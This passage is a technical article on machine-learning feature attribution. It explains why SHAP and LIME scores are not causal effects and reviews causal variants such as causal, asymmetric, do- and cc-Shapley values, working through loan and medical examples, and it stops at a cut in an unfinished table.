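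Although scores and causes are unrelated in general, they can be related in particular cases. Ma and Tourani prove that one variable scores higher than another if knowing the first makes the second useless for predicting the outcome, but not the other way round. In both earlier examples, the second feature has this advantage, but it is the confounder in one and the mediator in the other. The ranking therefore reflects which feature is more informative but doesn't identify its causal role.

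### How often people make the causal reading

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42 per cent of them, the writers drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, for example that a feature had a positive impact on the outcome. Another 15 per cent used ambiguous language. About three-quarters of the papers in the first group came from leading journals.

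Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions by simulating 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a linear rule for approval. They trained a neural network that was right 86 per cent of the time on new cases, then compared the SHAP and LIME scores for 100 applicants with the features' true effects. SHAP did no better than random numbers at finding the direction of the effects or their order of importance. LIME, with its default bins switched off, did better on both.

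Much of SHAP's failure comes from scoring features relative to their averages, rather than from anything causal. Even in a linear model, a score has the same sign as the feature's weight only for people whose value is above average, as with the loan applicant's income. One simulated applicant had no overdue payments, and that feature received the largest positive score. The score was a reasonable measure of how much his clean record had helped him, but it would be wrong to conclude that overdue payments help. Dividing every score by the feature value's distance from the average raised the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true ranking from near 0 to about 0.6.

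Other errors remain after that correction. The same applicant was married, which slightly improves the chance of approval in the simulation, yet his score for marriage was negative. Married applicants were also more likely to have a cosigner, which was a separate feature, so the exercise problem applies here too. The direct effect of marriage is so small that a slight error in the network may have reversed the sign. When Ragodos and colleagues made all the features independent, both explainers generally came closer to the true effects, and LIME became good at finding the three most important features, which it had rarely done before.

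Ragodos and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 simpler datasets with independent features, a linear rule and no noise. On datasets with more than 20 features, SHAP usually got the direction right less than half the time. One would expect about half for a linear model, so this result adds little to the point about signs. LIME did little better, which needs another explanation. The researchers suggest that with many features, a model has more ways to predict well without learning the true rule.

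Ragodos and colleagues also tried their corrections on real mortgage data from Boston and brought the scores closer to the coefficients of an earlier logistic regression. But those coefficients can also be confounded. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they use as a standard describe the data and are causal only under further assumptions, such as no omitted variables.

### Equally accurate models with different rankings

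When features are correlated, details such as the type of model or the random seed can determine which of them a model relies on. The outcome has only one set of causes, so when two accurate models produce different feature rankings, at most one ranking can match the order of the real effects.

In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to recognize people who had had a heart attack: a decision tree, a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model and a support vector machine. They used ten features for each of 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models were about equally accurate. Salih and colleagues report that SHAP gave the same top three features for all four models but ordered the other seven quite differently. Body mass index ranked last for the decision tree and the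 logistic regression, and much higher for the boosted trees.

For one participant, LIME even gave some features opposite signs in different models. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack prediction in two models and against it in the other two. Body mass index counted towards it only in the boosted-tree model. This was a single participant, and LIME's sampling noise may account for some of the reversals, but a doctor who saw only one of the four explanations would not have known that the others differed.

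Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no better explainer could remove this disagreement. Their work is an unreviewed preprint by independent researchers. It concerns rankings of features for a whole model, and it defines three properties that one might want:

- *Faithful*: the ranking follows the scores of the model that it explains.
- *Stable*: the ranking stays the same when somebody retrains the model.
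- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order.

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and one training run produces a model that relies more on income while another produces one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models, which is enough to prove the result.

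The conclusion therefore depends on whether training produces both kinds of model. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must if the two features are interchangeable in the population and the training method is random and treats features alike. Both orders are then equally likely. But real features are seldom interchangeable. If income carries even a little more information than the ratio, most training runs should favour it, given enough data. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but this can't show that the assumptions hold for a given dataset.

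For boosted trees and features with a correlation of 0.9, their basic formula predicts that the favoured feature gets 5.3 times the weight of the other, but they measured ratios of 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

They recommend training at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging the scores, so that interchangeable features end up tied. A tie is better than an arbitrary order, but if one of the tied features is a cause and the other merely accompanies it, their average scores are still equal. Agreement among models also doesn't show whether a feature is a cause. In the first example, late payments get a score of 3 in every accurate model of the bank's loss.

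### Scores as a source of hypotheses

Ragodos and colleagues would still let researchers use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses, as long as other methods then test them. This is sensible, because a ranking of 200 features takes little work to produce and can point to a relationship that nobody had thought of. If most of the top-ranked features are real causes, as in the finance simulations, testing those first will save a researcher a good deal of time.

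The test has to break the link with the confounder, which more of the same data won't do. A new sample of a million customers would again show that those with x = 3 cost the bank 3 on average. If the bank instead sent reminders to a random half of its customers, the two halves would have equally insecure jobs on average, so comparing their repayment rates would show whether the reminders worked.

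A randomized test can rule out false candidates, but it can't find a cause that isn't among the candidates. A health researcher who took her hypotheses from the model of exercise and weight would see a score of 0 for exercise and might never run a trial on it. To include exercise, she would already have to know or suspect that it affects weight.

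## Can a causal graph make the scores follow effects between features?

The loan applicant wants to know what the model would have predicted if she had paid her bills on time. Paying on time would also have changed her fees and savings. Neither marginal nor conditional scores can isolate such effects of one feature on another, but methods that use a causal graph, such as Basu's, try to.

### Letting the other features respond

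Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X(S) = x(S)) ].

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression, but they intervened on the numbers in the row. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so everything downstream of them in the causal graph changes as well. If S contains only late payments, the calculation sets everybody's late payments to four and lets their fees and savings change as a result. Incomes keep their usual distribution because late payments don't affect them. Conditional averaging would lower incomes too.

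The Shapley values of this v are the *causal Shapley values*. Each contribution to them splits into two parts. Suppose the calculation has already set the features in S and now adds feature i, and let R stand for the features that are still absent. The direct effect is

E[ f(x(S), x(i), X(R)) | do(x(S)) ] − E[ f(x(S), X(i), X(R)) | do(x(S)) ],

where do(x(S)) is short for do(X(S) = x(S)). Here the model receives the person's value of i, but the absent features keep the distribution they had before. The indirect effect is

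E[ f(x(S), x(i), X(R)) | do(x(S), x(i)) ] − E[ f(x(S), x(i), X(R)) | do(x(S)) ].

Now the model's input for i stays fixed, and the absent features change in response to i. Adding the two effects cancels their shared term and leaves v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

Marginal averaging draws the absent features from the same distribution whatever values the present features take, so the two terms of the indirect effect are equal and the scores contain only direct effects. This is why exercise scored 0 in the earlier model that predicted health risk from weight.

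### One model, four causal graphs

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a model that ignores its first feature, f = βx₂. Both features average 0, and the average of X₂ among people with X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. Let x₁ be late payments, x₂ be penalty fees, and f be the bank's predicted loss. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5 gets a prediction of 3, and the baseline is 0.

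The same data could come from any of four causal graphs:

- *Chain*: late payments lead to fees. Setting x₁ to 1 raises the expected fees to 0.5 and the expected prediction to 1. If late payments come first, they add 1 and the fees add 2. If the fees come first, they add 3, and late payments add nothing because the fees are already fixed. The average is (0.5, 2.5).
- *Fork*: fees drain people's accounts and make them pay late. Setting late payments leaves the fees alone, so the scores are (0, 3).
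- *Confounder*: losing a job leads people both to pay late and to run up overdraft fees. Setting late payments again leaves the fees alone, and the scores are (0, 3).
- *Cycle*: late payments and fees each lead to more of the other. Setting late payments raises the fees, as in the chain. Setting the fees also changes late payments, but the model ignores those, so the scores are (0.5, 2.5).

Marginal scores are (0, 3) and conditional scores are (0.5, 2.5) under all four graphs. Only the causal scores change with the graph, and the correct answer to the applicant's question also depends on the graph.

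But the size of the causal score isn't the answer to her question. In the chain, reducing her late payments from 1 to the average of 0 would reduce her fees from 1.5 to 1 and the prediction from 3 to 2. This effect of 1 is twice the score of 0.5, because half of the orders fix the fees before late payments can affect them.

A more detailed graph makes the gap between a feature's score and its total effect larger. Suppose late payments lead to fees, fees reduce savings, and the model uses only savings. Late payments contribute only when they come first, which happens in one-third of the orderings, so their score is a third of their total effect. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) objects that a feature loses importance merely because the graph includes variables downstream of it. The total effect can be calculated without averaging over orderings, as v({i}) − v(∅), which is 1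 in the two-feature chain. With a non-linear model, this difference is still an average over the population and may differ from the effect for one applicant.

### Putting causes first

Excluding the orders in which fees come first also stops the fees from blocking the effect of late payments. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages only over orders in which every known cause precedes its effects. In the chain, this leaves one order, and the scores are (1, 2). Late payments get their full effect of 1. The fees get the part of the prediction that late payments don't explain, which is 2 because the fees are 1 above the 0.5 expected from late payments and the model doubles that excess.

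The method drops Shapley's symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. It needs only part of the causal graph. If the analyst knows only that one feature causes another, she excludes the orders that put the effect before the cause and gives the rest equal weight.

Frye and colleagues combine this rule with conditional averaging, which gives the wrong answer when a confounder links the features. Heskes and colleagues therefore combine it with their own value function. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, sets out which pattern each method produces. With the numbers above, the scores for (late payments, fees) are:

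| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Conditional | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| Causal | (0.5, 2.5) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| Asymmetric causal | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0.5, 2.5) |

On census data, the choice of orders changed which feature looked most important. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used only the orders that put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which are one in 495 of the possible orders. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. The asymmetric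 calculation counts all of these links as effects of sex. That assumption comes from the order the analyst chose, and the scores are not evidence for it.

Frye and colleagues also reversed the order to test for discrimination. They simulated university admissions in which women more often applied to the competitive department. In the fair version, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the unfair version, men also got more referrals, which the data did not record. The two versions had similar admission rates, with 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women admitted in the fair one and 64 and 36 per cent in the unfair one. When department came before gender in the order, the score for gender was close to zero for the fair data and clearly above zero for the unfair data.

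The test works here because no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and admission. If unrecorded school grades influenced both, department would be a collider. Men and women in the same department would then tend to have different grades, and gender could get a score even if the university treated everyone alike.

### An arrow of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues found that asymmetric scores can change sharply when an analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. In one example, a network computes the XOR function, returning 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The features are independent, and each is 1 half the time. The expected output is 1/2 at baseline and stays there when only one feature is known. For a row with output 1, whichever feature comes second therefore adds 1/2, so each scores 1/4 when averaged over both orders.

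Now the analyst declares that x₁ causes x₂, although the effect has zero strength. The data and the model are unchanged, and the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4. The asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, because x₂ now always comes second.

The score of 0 is defensible, since setting x₁ alone leaves the expected output at 1/2. But an analyst may be unsure whether a very weak arrow exists, and her answer determines whether x₁ gets half the credit or none. Heskes and colleagues prefer asymmetric scores only where causes follow a clear order in time.

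### Scoring arrows instead of features

A single score per feature can't show both that the fees account for the whole prediction of 3 and that late payments account for 1 of it. Wang and colleagues avoid having to choose between the two by scoring the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. Each arrow passes the current value of the variable at its start to the variable at its end. They remove an arrow by having the variable at its end keep using the baseline value of the variable at its start.

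The program starts with every variable at its baseline and sends the person's values along one path at a time, from the sources of the graph to the model's output. Whenever the output changes, the program credits the change to every arrow on that path. It repeats this with the paths in different orders and averages the results.

In the chain, other causes besides late payments must have raised the applicant's fees, so the graph needs a source for them:

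| Arrow | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Late payments → fees | 1 |
| Other causes → fees | 2 |
| Fees → prediction | 3 |

The credit flowing into a variable equals the credit flowing out, so the first two scores add up to the third. The same table shows both the marginal score of the fees (3) and the asymmetric scores (1 and 2). Unlike with causal Shapley values, adding a step to the path doesn't shrink the credit for late payments.

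Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, for which they could calculate each feature's direct effect and the effect of intervening on it. On data from a national health and nutrition survey, Shapley Flow had no error on either. Marginal scores had no error on direct effects but an average error of 0.8 on interventions. Conditional and asymmetric scores had errors on both. The results confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether the graph is right, because the researchers calculated the correct answers from the same graph they gave to Shapley Flow. They drew the graph from their own limited knowledge of the subject and call it an oversimplification.

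Their boosted-tree model of the same survey gives a better reason to use causal information. For one person, age had a marginal score of 0.10, an asymmetric score of 0.16 and a conditional score of −0.26. The negative score would suggest that age protects against death. It arose because the person's magnesium level was typical of somebody older. When magnesium came first in the order, learning the true age lowered the expected age, and the predicted risk fell with it. Magnesium doesn't make people older, so a method that follows the causal graph doesn't use magnesium to estimate age.

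Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a complete causal graph. A graph of 18 measurements can also have far more arrows than features, and they showed only the ten arrows with the largest scores.

### What the analyst has to supply

Causal Shapley values need less information. Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst to sort the features into groups in causal order and to say whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The program then goes through the groups in order and draws values for the absent features, conditional on the values in earlier groups. If the features in a group affect one another, it also conditions on the present features in that group. The package described in *shapr* (2025) calculates both causal and asymmetric Shapley values from this information.

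The method returns marginal Shapley values if the analyst puts all the features into one group with a hidden common cause, and conditional ones if she says that the features all affect one another. So anyone who uses marginal scores to claim that a feature affects the prediction assumes that no feature affects any other, and anyone who uses conditional scores assumes that correlated features all affect one another. Even a rough causal order is usually more plausible than either assumption.

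However, the groups can't represent a hidden cause that affects features in different groups. For example, suppose job loss both makes people pay late and uses up their savings. If the analyst puts late payments in an earlier group than savings, the method counts the whole correlation between them as an effect of late payments on savings.

Heskes and colleagues applied the method to bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a boosted-tree model on the long-term trend, the season and four weather variables, and placed them in that causal order. They then compared a day in October with a day in December, both about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day.

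- Marginal scores explained both days in much the same way, mostly by temperature.
- Asymmetric scores put most of the weight on season.
- Causal Shapley values credited both, and gave the two days different explanations.

Thirteen degrees is cool for October and warm for December, but the marginal scores don't reflect this. The causal explanation is therefore more informative, though no experiment could show that its split between season and temperature is correct. Heskes and colleagues appeal to research on how people assign causes, and they leave the question of whether it serves users better to future studies.

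Using a causal graph doesn't always change the scores much. When Heskes and colleagues explained a model that detects dementia and mild cognitive impairment, the features depended only weakly on one another, and the marginal and causal scores were similar.

### Learning the graph from data

Few analysts can draw a graph for dozens of features. The method in *Causal SHAP* tries to learn it:

1. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every two variables. It deletes a line if the two are independent once some of the other variables are known, and then turns some of the remaining lines into arrows.
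2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Multiplying the strengths along each path to the outcome and adding up the paths gives the feature's total effect, W.
3. The program calculates causal Shapley values with the learned graph.
4. It multiplies each score by |W| as a share of the total for all features, then rescales the scores so that they again add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

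In one simulation, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also made people drink more coffee, which was harmless. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, more than the 0.36 it gave stress. Causal SHAP gave coffee 0. It gave smoking 5.35 and stress 0.26, close to the reference scores of 5.22 and 0.25 that the researchers got by running SHAP without the coffee feature.

Coffee's score of 0 correctly reflects its lack of effect on cancer, but it is wrong as an explanation of the prediction. Step 4 produces the 0 by weighting the scores by effects on the real outcome. KernelSHAP gave coffee some credit, which it never does for a feature that the model ignores, so the model must have used coffee. Somebody who drank less of it would get a lower predicted risk.

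Step 4 also distorts scores that need no correction. Suppose f = 2a + b, where a and b are independent causes of the outcome, average 0 and have total effects of 2 and 1. At (1, 1), the causal Shapley values are 2 and 1. Multiplying them by 2/3 and 1/3 and rescaling gives 2.4 and 0.6, so a feature with twice the effect gets four times the score. At (1, −3), the correct scores are 2 and −3. Weighting changes them to 4/3 and −1, which add up to 1/3. To make them add up to the prediction of −1, the program multiplies both by −3 and returns −4 and 3, which reverses the sign of both correct scores.

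On real medical data, the researchers added features to a model in order of their scores and measured how well the model separated patients from healthy people. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached 0.8594 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8589 for conditional scores. For colorectal cancer, it reached 0.6271, compared with 0.6263 for KernelSHAP. The results varied by about 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, so these differences mean little. A feature can also do well on this test by predicting the disease without causing it. The researchers did not compare Causal SHAP with the method of Heskes and colleagues.

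The larger difficulty is in step 1. The PC algorithm finds the direction of an arrow mainly from colliders, which are variables affected by two others. In the simulation, smoking and stress were independent and both affected coffee, which is the pattern the algorithm can detect. If the data contain only late payments and fees, it can link the two but can't tell which affects the other. This matters because the correct scores are (0.5, 2.5) for one direction and (0, 3) for the other. The algorithm also assumes that no hidden variable affects the data, so it can't account for an unrecorded job loss.

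An analyst who is unsure of the graph can calculate the scores under each plausible version. Bucur cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues on social conditions and the spread of COVID-19, which considered three partial graphs. In the loan example, the fees score at least 2.5 whichever way the arrow points, while the score for late payments depends on the arrow's direction.

### Relations that the database guarantees

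Some relations between features are certain. A person's age determines her life stage, for example, and a database may record this as a rule. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses such rules to keep the altered rows consistent. In its example, a model rejects a 35-year-old's loan application. KernelSHAP combines her age with the life stage "older" from another applicant's row, and life stage gets the highest score, 0.23. RelShap fills in "middle" whenever her age is present, and life stage then scores 0 while age scores highest.

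To test the method, Lee and colleagues built a model that depended only on age for possible rows but also responded to life stage for impossible ones. As they strengthened that response, KernelSHAP ranked life stage first increasingly often, while RelShap always ranked age first. About 32 per cent of the feature sets that KernelSHAP evaluated broke the rule linking age to life stage, compared with about 5 per cent for conditional averaging and for ManifoldShap, and none for RelShap. RelShap could hardly have failed, because the test used the same rule that RelShap enforces. The researchers' survey of nine datasets is better evidence that the problem is common. On average, the usual methods broke at least one known relation in 64 to 74 per cent of the sets they evaluated.

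These rules specify which values determine which others, and that can differ from what causes what. If the bank charges $25 for each late payment, four late payments determine that the fees are $100, and fees of $100 determine that the customer paid late four times, but the late payments cause the fees and not the reverse.

An optional mode of RelShap also traces each row back to the original tables. Because only one applicant in the example is 35, fixing her age also fixes her employment and her total transactions. If age comes first in the order, it gets credit for everything in her row. Her age didn't cause those other values, and adding another 35-year-old to the table could change the scores. Lee and colleagues also warn that a small dataset can suggest rules that don't hold.

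### A correct graph and a wrong conclusion

Frye and colleagues advise users to have a domain expert verify any causal information, because wrong information would cancel the benefit of their method. After that check, the applicant could rely on a causal score to judge whether paying on time would have improved her prediction, and on v({i}) − v(∅) to estimate by how much.

The bank's managers would still not know whether reminders lead to more repaid loans. As Basu points out, a feature can matter to the model's output but be irrelevant to the real target.

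A causal graph of the features doesn't prevent this, because every method in this family that explains the prediction averages the outputs of f. To score effects on repayment, a method must use the outcome itself in its value function, as do-Shapley values do.

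## Can Shapley values be built for the outcome instead of the prediction?

The bank's managers want scores for repayment itself. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, provide them by keeping the interventions that Heskes and colleagues use for causal Shapley values and replacing the model's output with the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X(S) = x(S)) ].

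The Shapley values of this v are called *do-Shapley values*. The formula contains no model f, so an analyst can explain an outcome even if nobody has trained a model to predict it.

In the version of the bank's example where late payments themselves cause some of the loss, job insecurity is Z, late payments are X = Z + noise, and the bank's loss is Y = 2Z + 0.5X. If the bank has no record of Z, the most accurate model predicts a loss of 1.5x, and SHAP gives a customer with x = 3 a score of 4.5. Her do-Shapley value is 1.5, because setting late payments to 3 adds 0.5 × 3 to the expected loss without changing job insecurity.

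If job insecurity gets a score too, and hers is z = 2, then v({X}) = 1.5, v({Z}) = 5 and v({X, Z}) = 5.5.

| Order | What late payments add | What job insecurity adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments first | 1.5 | 4 |
| Job insecurity first | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 4.5 |

Late payments add less when job insecurity comes first, because an insecurity of 2 already raises the expected late payments to 2. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) write that the metric "strictly isolates the total causal effect" of a feature. That is too strong. As with causal Shapley values, the total effect is v({X}) − v(∅), which is 1.5 here, while the score is 1.

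Jung and colleagues prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy four axioms:

- The scores add up to the effect of setting all the features, measured from the average outcome.
- A feature scores zero if setting it never changes the outcome, whichever other features are already set.
- Two features get equal scores if setting either one has the same effect, whichever other features are already set.
- The scores of any group of features approximate the effect of setting that group, in the sense of a weighted least-squares fit.

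Unlike Shapley's own axioms, these refer to interventions on the outcome, so they determine v as well.

### When the data can determine the scores

The bank can't run an experiment for every set S, so it has to calculate v(S) from ordinary records and a causal graph. An effect is *identifiable* if the graph and the distribution of the recorded data leave only one possible value for it.

A hidden confounder can prevent this. Suppose the bank records only late payments and losses, and consider two possible worlds. In the first, late payments are harmless and Y = 2Z. In the second, job insecurity has no influence on losses, and Y = X + noise, where the noise has variance 2. If everything is normally distributed, the records have the same distribution in both worlds. But for x = 3 the do-Shapley value is 0 in the first world and 3 in the second, and the bank can't determine which is right by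 collecting more of these records.

A do-Shapley calculation requires the effect of every set S to be identifiable. Checking each set separately would take over a million checks with 20 features. Jung and colleagues found a sufficient condition that a computer can check quickly. The scores are identifiable if no feature is linked, through one or more hidden common causes, to anything it directly affects. A graph that fails this condition may still be usable. Witter and colleagues prove that the scores are identifiable if and only if the effect of each single feature is. With 20 features, the analyst therefore needs only 20 checks and can run them before training anything.

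If there are no hidden confounders, we can calculate the do-Shapley value function by drawing the absent features in causal order, as for causal Shapley values, and averaging E[Y | all features] over the draws. If no feature affects any other, the absent features keep their usual joint distribution, so the value function is the marginal one for a perfect model. Marginal SHAP scores for a perfect model are then do-Shapley values.

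### Three ways to estimate an effect

Jung and colleagues offer three estimators of v(S) for discrete features. Suppose the bank wants the expected loss if everybody had four late payments.

*Inverse probability weighting* uses only the customers who actually had four late payments. It gives each a weight of 1 divided by the probability of having four, given the features that come earlier in the graph. If 5 per cent of customers with secure jobs and 50 per cent of customers with insecure jobs have four late payments, the weights are 20 and 2. The weighted group then has the same mix of jobs as the whole population.

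*Outcome regression* means training a model to predict the loss, setting the number of late payments to four for everybody, and averaging the predictions. Larger sets S may need a series of such regressions.

The third estimator uses double machine learning to combine the other two, so that its error depends on the product of their errors. If the probabilities and the regression each have an error of about 0.1, the product is 0.01. The estimate also approaches the true value even if only one of the two models is right.

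Jung and colleagues tested the three estimators on simulated data with three features and up to 1,000 rows. The estimators did about equally well under good conditions. When the researchers added errors to the fitted models or misspecified one of them, double machine learning did best. Its feature rankings were also close to those from the true do-Shapley values, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 across three causal graphs, compared with −0.74 to 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. The researchers knew the correct graphs, so the results don't show how well the estimators work when an analyst gets an arrow wrong.

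### One causal model for all the sets

Each set S can require its own formula. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives a salary example in which estimating the effect of education requires averaging over age, while estimating the effect of seniority requires averaging over both age and education. Deriving a million such formulas by hand and training models for each is infeasible.

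Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model, which represents each variable as a learned function of its direct causes plus noise. To estimate v({late payments}), the program fixes late payments at the customer's value, generates the other variables in causal order and averages the resulting outcomes. The learned functions may differ from the real mechanisms, but this doesn't matter for an identifiable effect, because every model with the right graph and data distribution gives the same answer. The program would also return a number for an effect that isn't identifiable, such as the one in the bank's two worlds, so identifiability has to be checked first.

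In simulations with a known graph, the causal models that fitted the data better also produced more accurate scores, and a purely linear model did worst. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is sensitive to errors in the graph and lacks the double robustness of Jung and colleagues' best estimator.

Do-Shapley values can leave part of a person's outcome unexplained. They add up to the expected outcome for someone with that person's features, minus the average outcome. If a customer was expected to cost the bank 3 but cost it 5, the values leave 2 unexplained. Parafita and colleagues show that the do-Shapley value of the noise is exactly this 2 when the noise in the outcome is additive and no hidden factor affects both the outcome and a feature.

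### Fewer sets to evaluate

The graph can make many sets redundant. In the chain A → B → Y, once B is fixed, setting A has no further effect on Y, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). Parafita and colleagues reduce each set to the features that still have an open path to the outcome and store the result for reuse. Features with no path to the outcome score zero, so the program can drop them at the start.

For a simulated graph with 100 features, they averaged over 1,000 random orders. Explaining one row took about 21 minutes with this algorithm and 26 minutes without it, after 16 seconds of training. The run shows that the method is feasible with many features, although the system was linear, so simulating it took little compute.

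Witter and colleagues go further and list all the distinct values directly from the graph. A chain of 20 features has over a million sets but only 21 distinct values, one for each feature and one for the baseline. Evaluating those 21 gives exact scores. But if all 20 features affect the outcome directly, every set has its own value and the method saves no evaluations.

For graphs with too many distinct values, Witter and colleagues provide an estimator that never queries two equivalent sets. Its error falls to the limit of the computer's precision once it has enough queries to cover every distinct value, while the best general-purpose estimators were still inexact with twice as many. They counted the distinct values for 156 real datasets and often found far fewer than the worst case. But the true graphs for these datasets are unknown, so they learned graphs from the data and treated them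 as correct. The experiments therefore measure the algorithm's speed and numerical precision, and can't show whether the scores match real effects.

### Intrinsic causal contributions

Do-Shapley values give credit to a feature that only passes on the influence of an earlier one. Suppose a bank charges a fixed fee for each late payment, and its loss on a customer depends only on the fees. If all three are measured as differences from their averages, in units that make them equal, a customer with a value of 2 for late payments also has a value of 2 for fees and for loss. Setting either feature to 2 raises the expected loss by 2, and then setting the other to 2 adds nothing, so each feature gets a do-Shapley value of 1, the average of its effects in the two possible orders.

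*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) measures what each variable contributes beyond what it inherits from its causes. The method writes each variable as a function of its own noise term and those of the variables upstream of it. Here the noise in late payments determines everything and the fees have no noise of their own, so late payments get all the credit.

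If customers also run up fees for other reasons, the fees do contribute. If late payments have variance 1 and the other fees are independent of them with variance 0.25, the loss has variance 1.25, of which late payments contribute 1 and the fees 0.25. For non-linear systems, the method averages each noise term's contribution over all orderings of the noise terms, as a Shapley value does.

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues define a *structure-preserving intervention* to give these numbers a causal meaning. It randomizes the fees in a way that mimics their usual dependence on late payments, so the joint distribution of the data stays the same. Setting the fees with do(·) would remove this dependence.

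The two methods suit different questions. Intrinsic contributions divide up the variance (or the entropy, another measure of uncertainty) of the outcome in a population. The managers can use them to find where the variation in losses originates, but a contribution of 1 has no sign, so they can't learn from it whether late payments raise or lower the loss. A do-Shapley value has a sign and applies to one customer.

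Jung, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues object that intrinsic contributions violate the symmetry axiom. In the fee example, setting late payments and setting fees have the same effect on the loss, but late payments get all the credit. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. To a manager who could waive the fees, they matter as much as the late payments.

### How breakfast comes to count against diabetes

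In the examples so far, the features come before the outcome. But in medicine, many features are symptoms or test results caused by the outcome. An example in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that such features can distort the scores of others.

A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to find out whether he has diabetes, but he has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In the example,

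G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is his carbohydrate intake and Y is 1 if he has diabetes and 0 if not. Intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Yet the ordinary Shapley values of C are negative for large breakfasts, as though carbohydrates protected against the disease.

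Consider only patients with a glucose reading of 130:

1. After a small breakfast of C = 30, we would expect a reading of 97 without diabetes and 137 with it. The actual reading is much closer to 137, and the probability of diabetes is 97 per cent.
2. After a large breakfast of C = 90, we would expect 121 without diabetes and 161 with it. The reading is closer to 121, and the probability is 0.2 per cent.
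3. Among patients with this reading, a larger breakfast therefore goes with less diabetes, although the two are unrelated among patients in general.

Glucose is a collider, since both breakfast and diabetes affect it. Holding its value fixed creates a correlation between its causes, which is called *collider bias*. Among people with the same high reading, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for part of the reading.

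The Shapley formula includes this comparison. Martin and Haufe use the conditional version for the outcome, with v(S) = E[Y | X(S)]. The score for C averages its contributions over the two orders in which C and glucose can be added. If C comes first, it contributes nothing, because breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. If glucose comes first, the probability of diabetes is 17.7 per cent for a reading of 130, and learning that C = 90 lowers it to 0.2 per cent. The score is (0 − 17.5)/2, or about −8.8 percentage points.

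The score reasonably describes how information changes the diagnosis, because a doctor who learns of the large breakfast should be less worried by the reading. But it would be wrong to interpret it to mean that breakfast prevents diabetes. Eating more wouldn't even lower the predicted risk, because the best prediction depends on G − 0.4C and each extra unit of carbohydrate raises G by 0.4, so the two changes cancel.

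Statisticians call C a *suppressor variable*. It improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature, here the part of the glucose reading due to breakfast. Definitions vary, and Martin and Haufe use the term for any feature with a path to the outcome that runs through a collider.

### Intervening on the other features

Martin and Haufe's remedy treats the feature being scored differently from the others, which they call its context. The method observes the scored feature but intervenes on the context. When X(j) joins the set S, it contributes

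E[ Y | X(j), do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

where do(S) sets the features in S to the person's values. Averaging these contributions with the usual Shapley weights gives the *cc-Shapley value*, short for "causal context".

Setting glucose to 130 from outside removes the arrows into it from breakfast and diabetes, as if the laboratory printed 130 on every report. The reading then carries no information about diabetes, so a large breakfast can't make diabetes less likely by accounting for the reading, and C scores zero. More generally, intervening on the context can't open a path through a collider, so a feature whose paths to the outcome are all blocked from the start always scores zero.

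The score of glucose stays the same as before. Nothing in the graph causes C, so setting C and observing it give the same result. For two patients with a reading of 130, the formulas give these scores in percentage points:

| | C = 30 | C = 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
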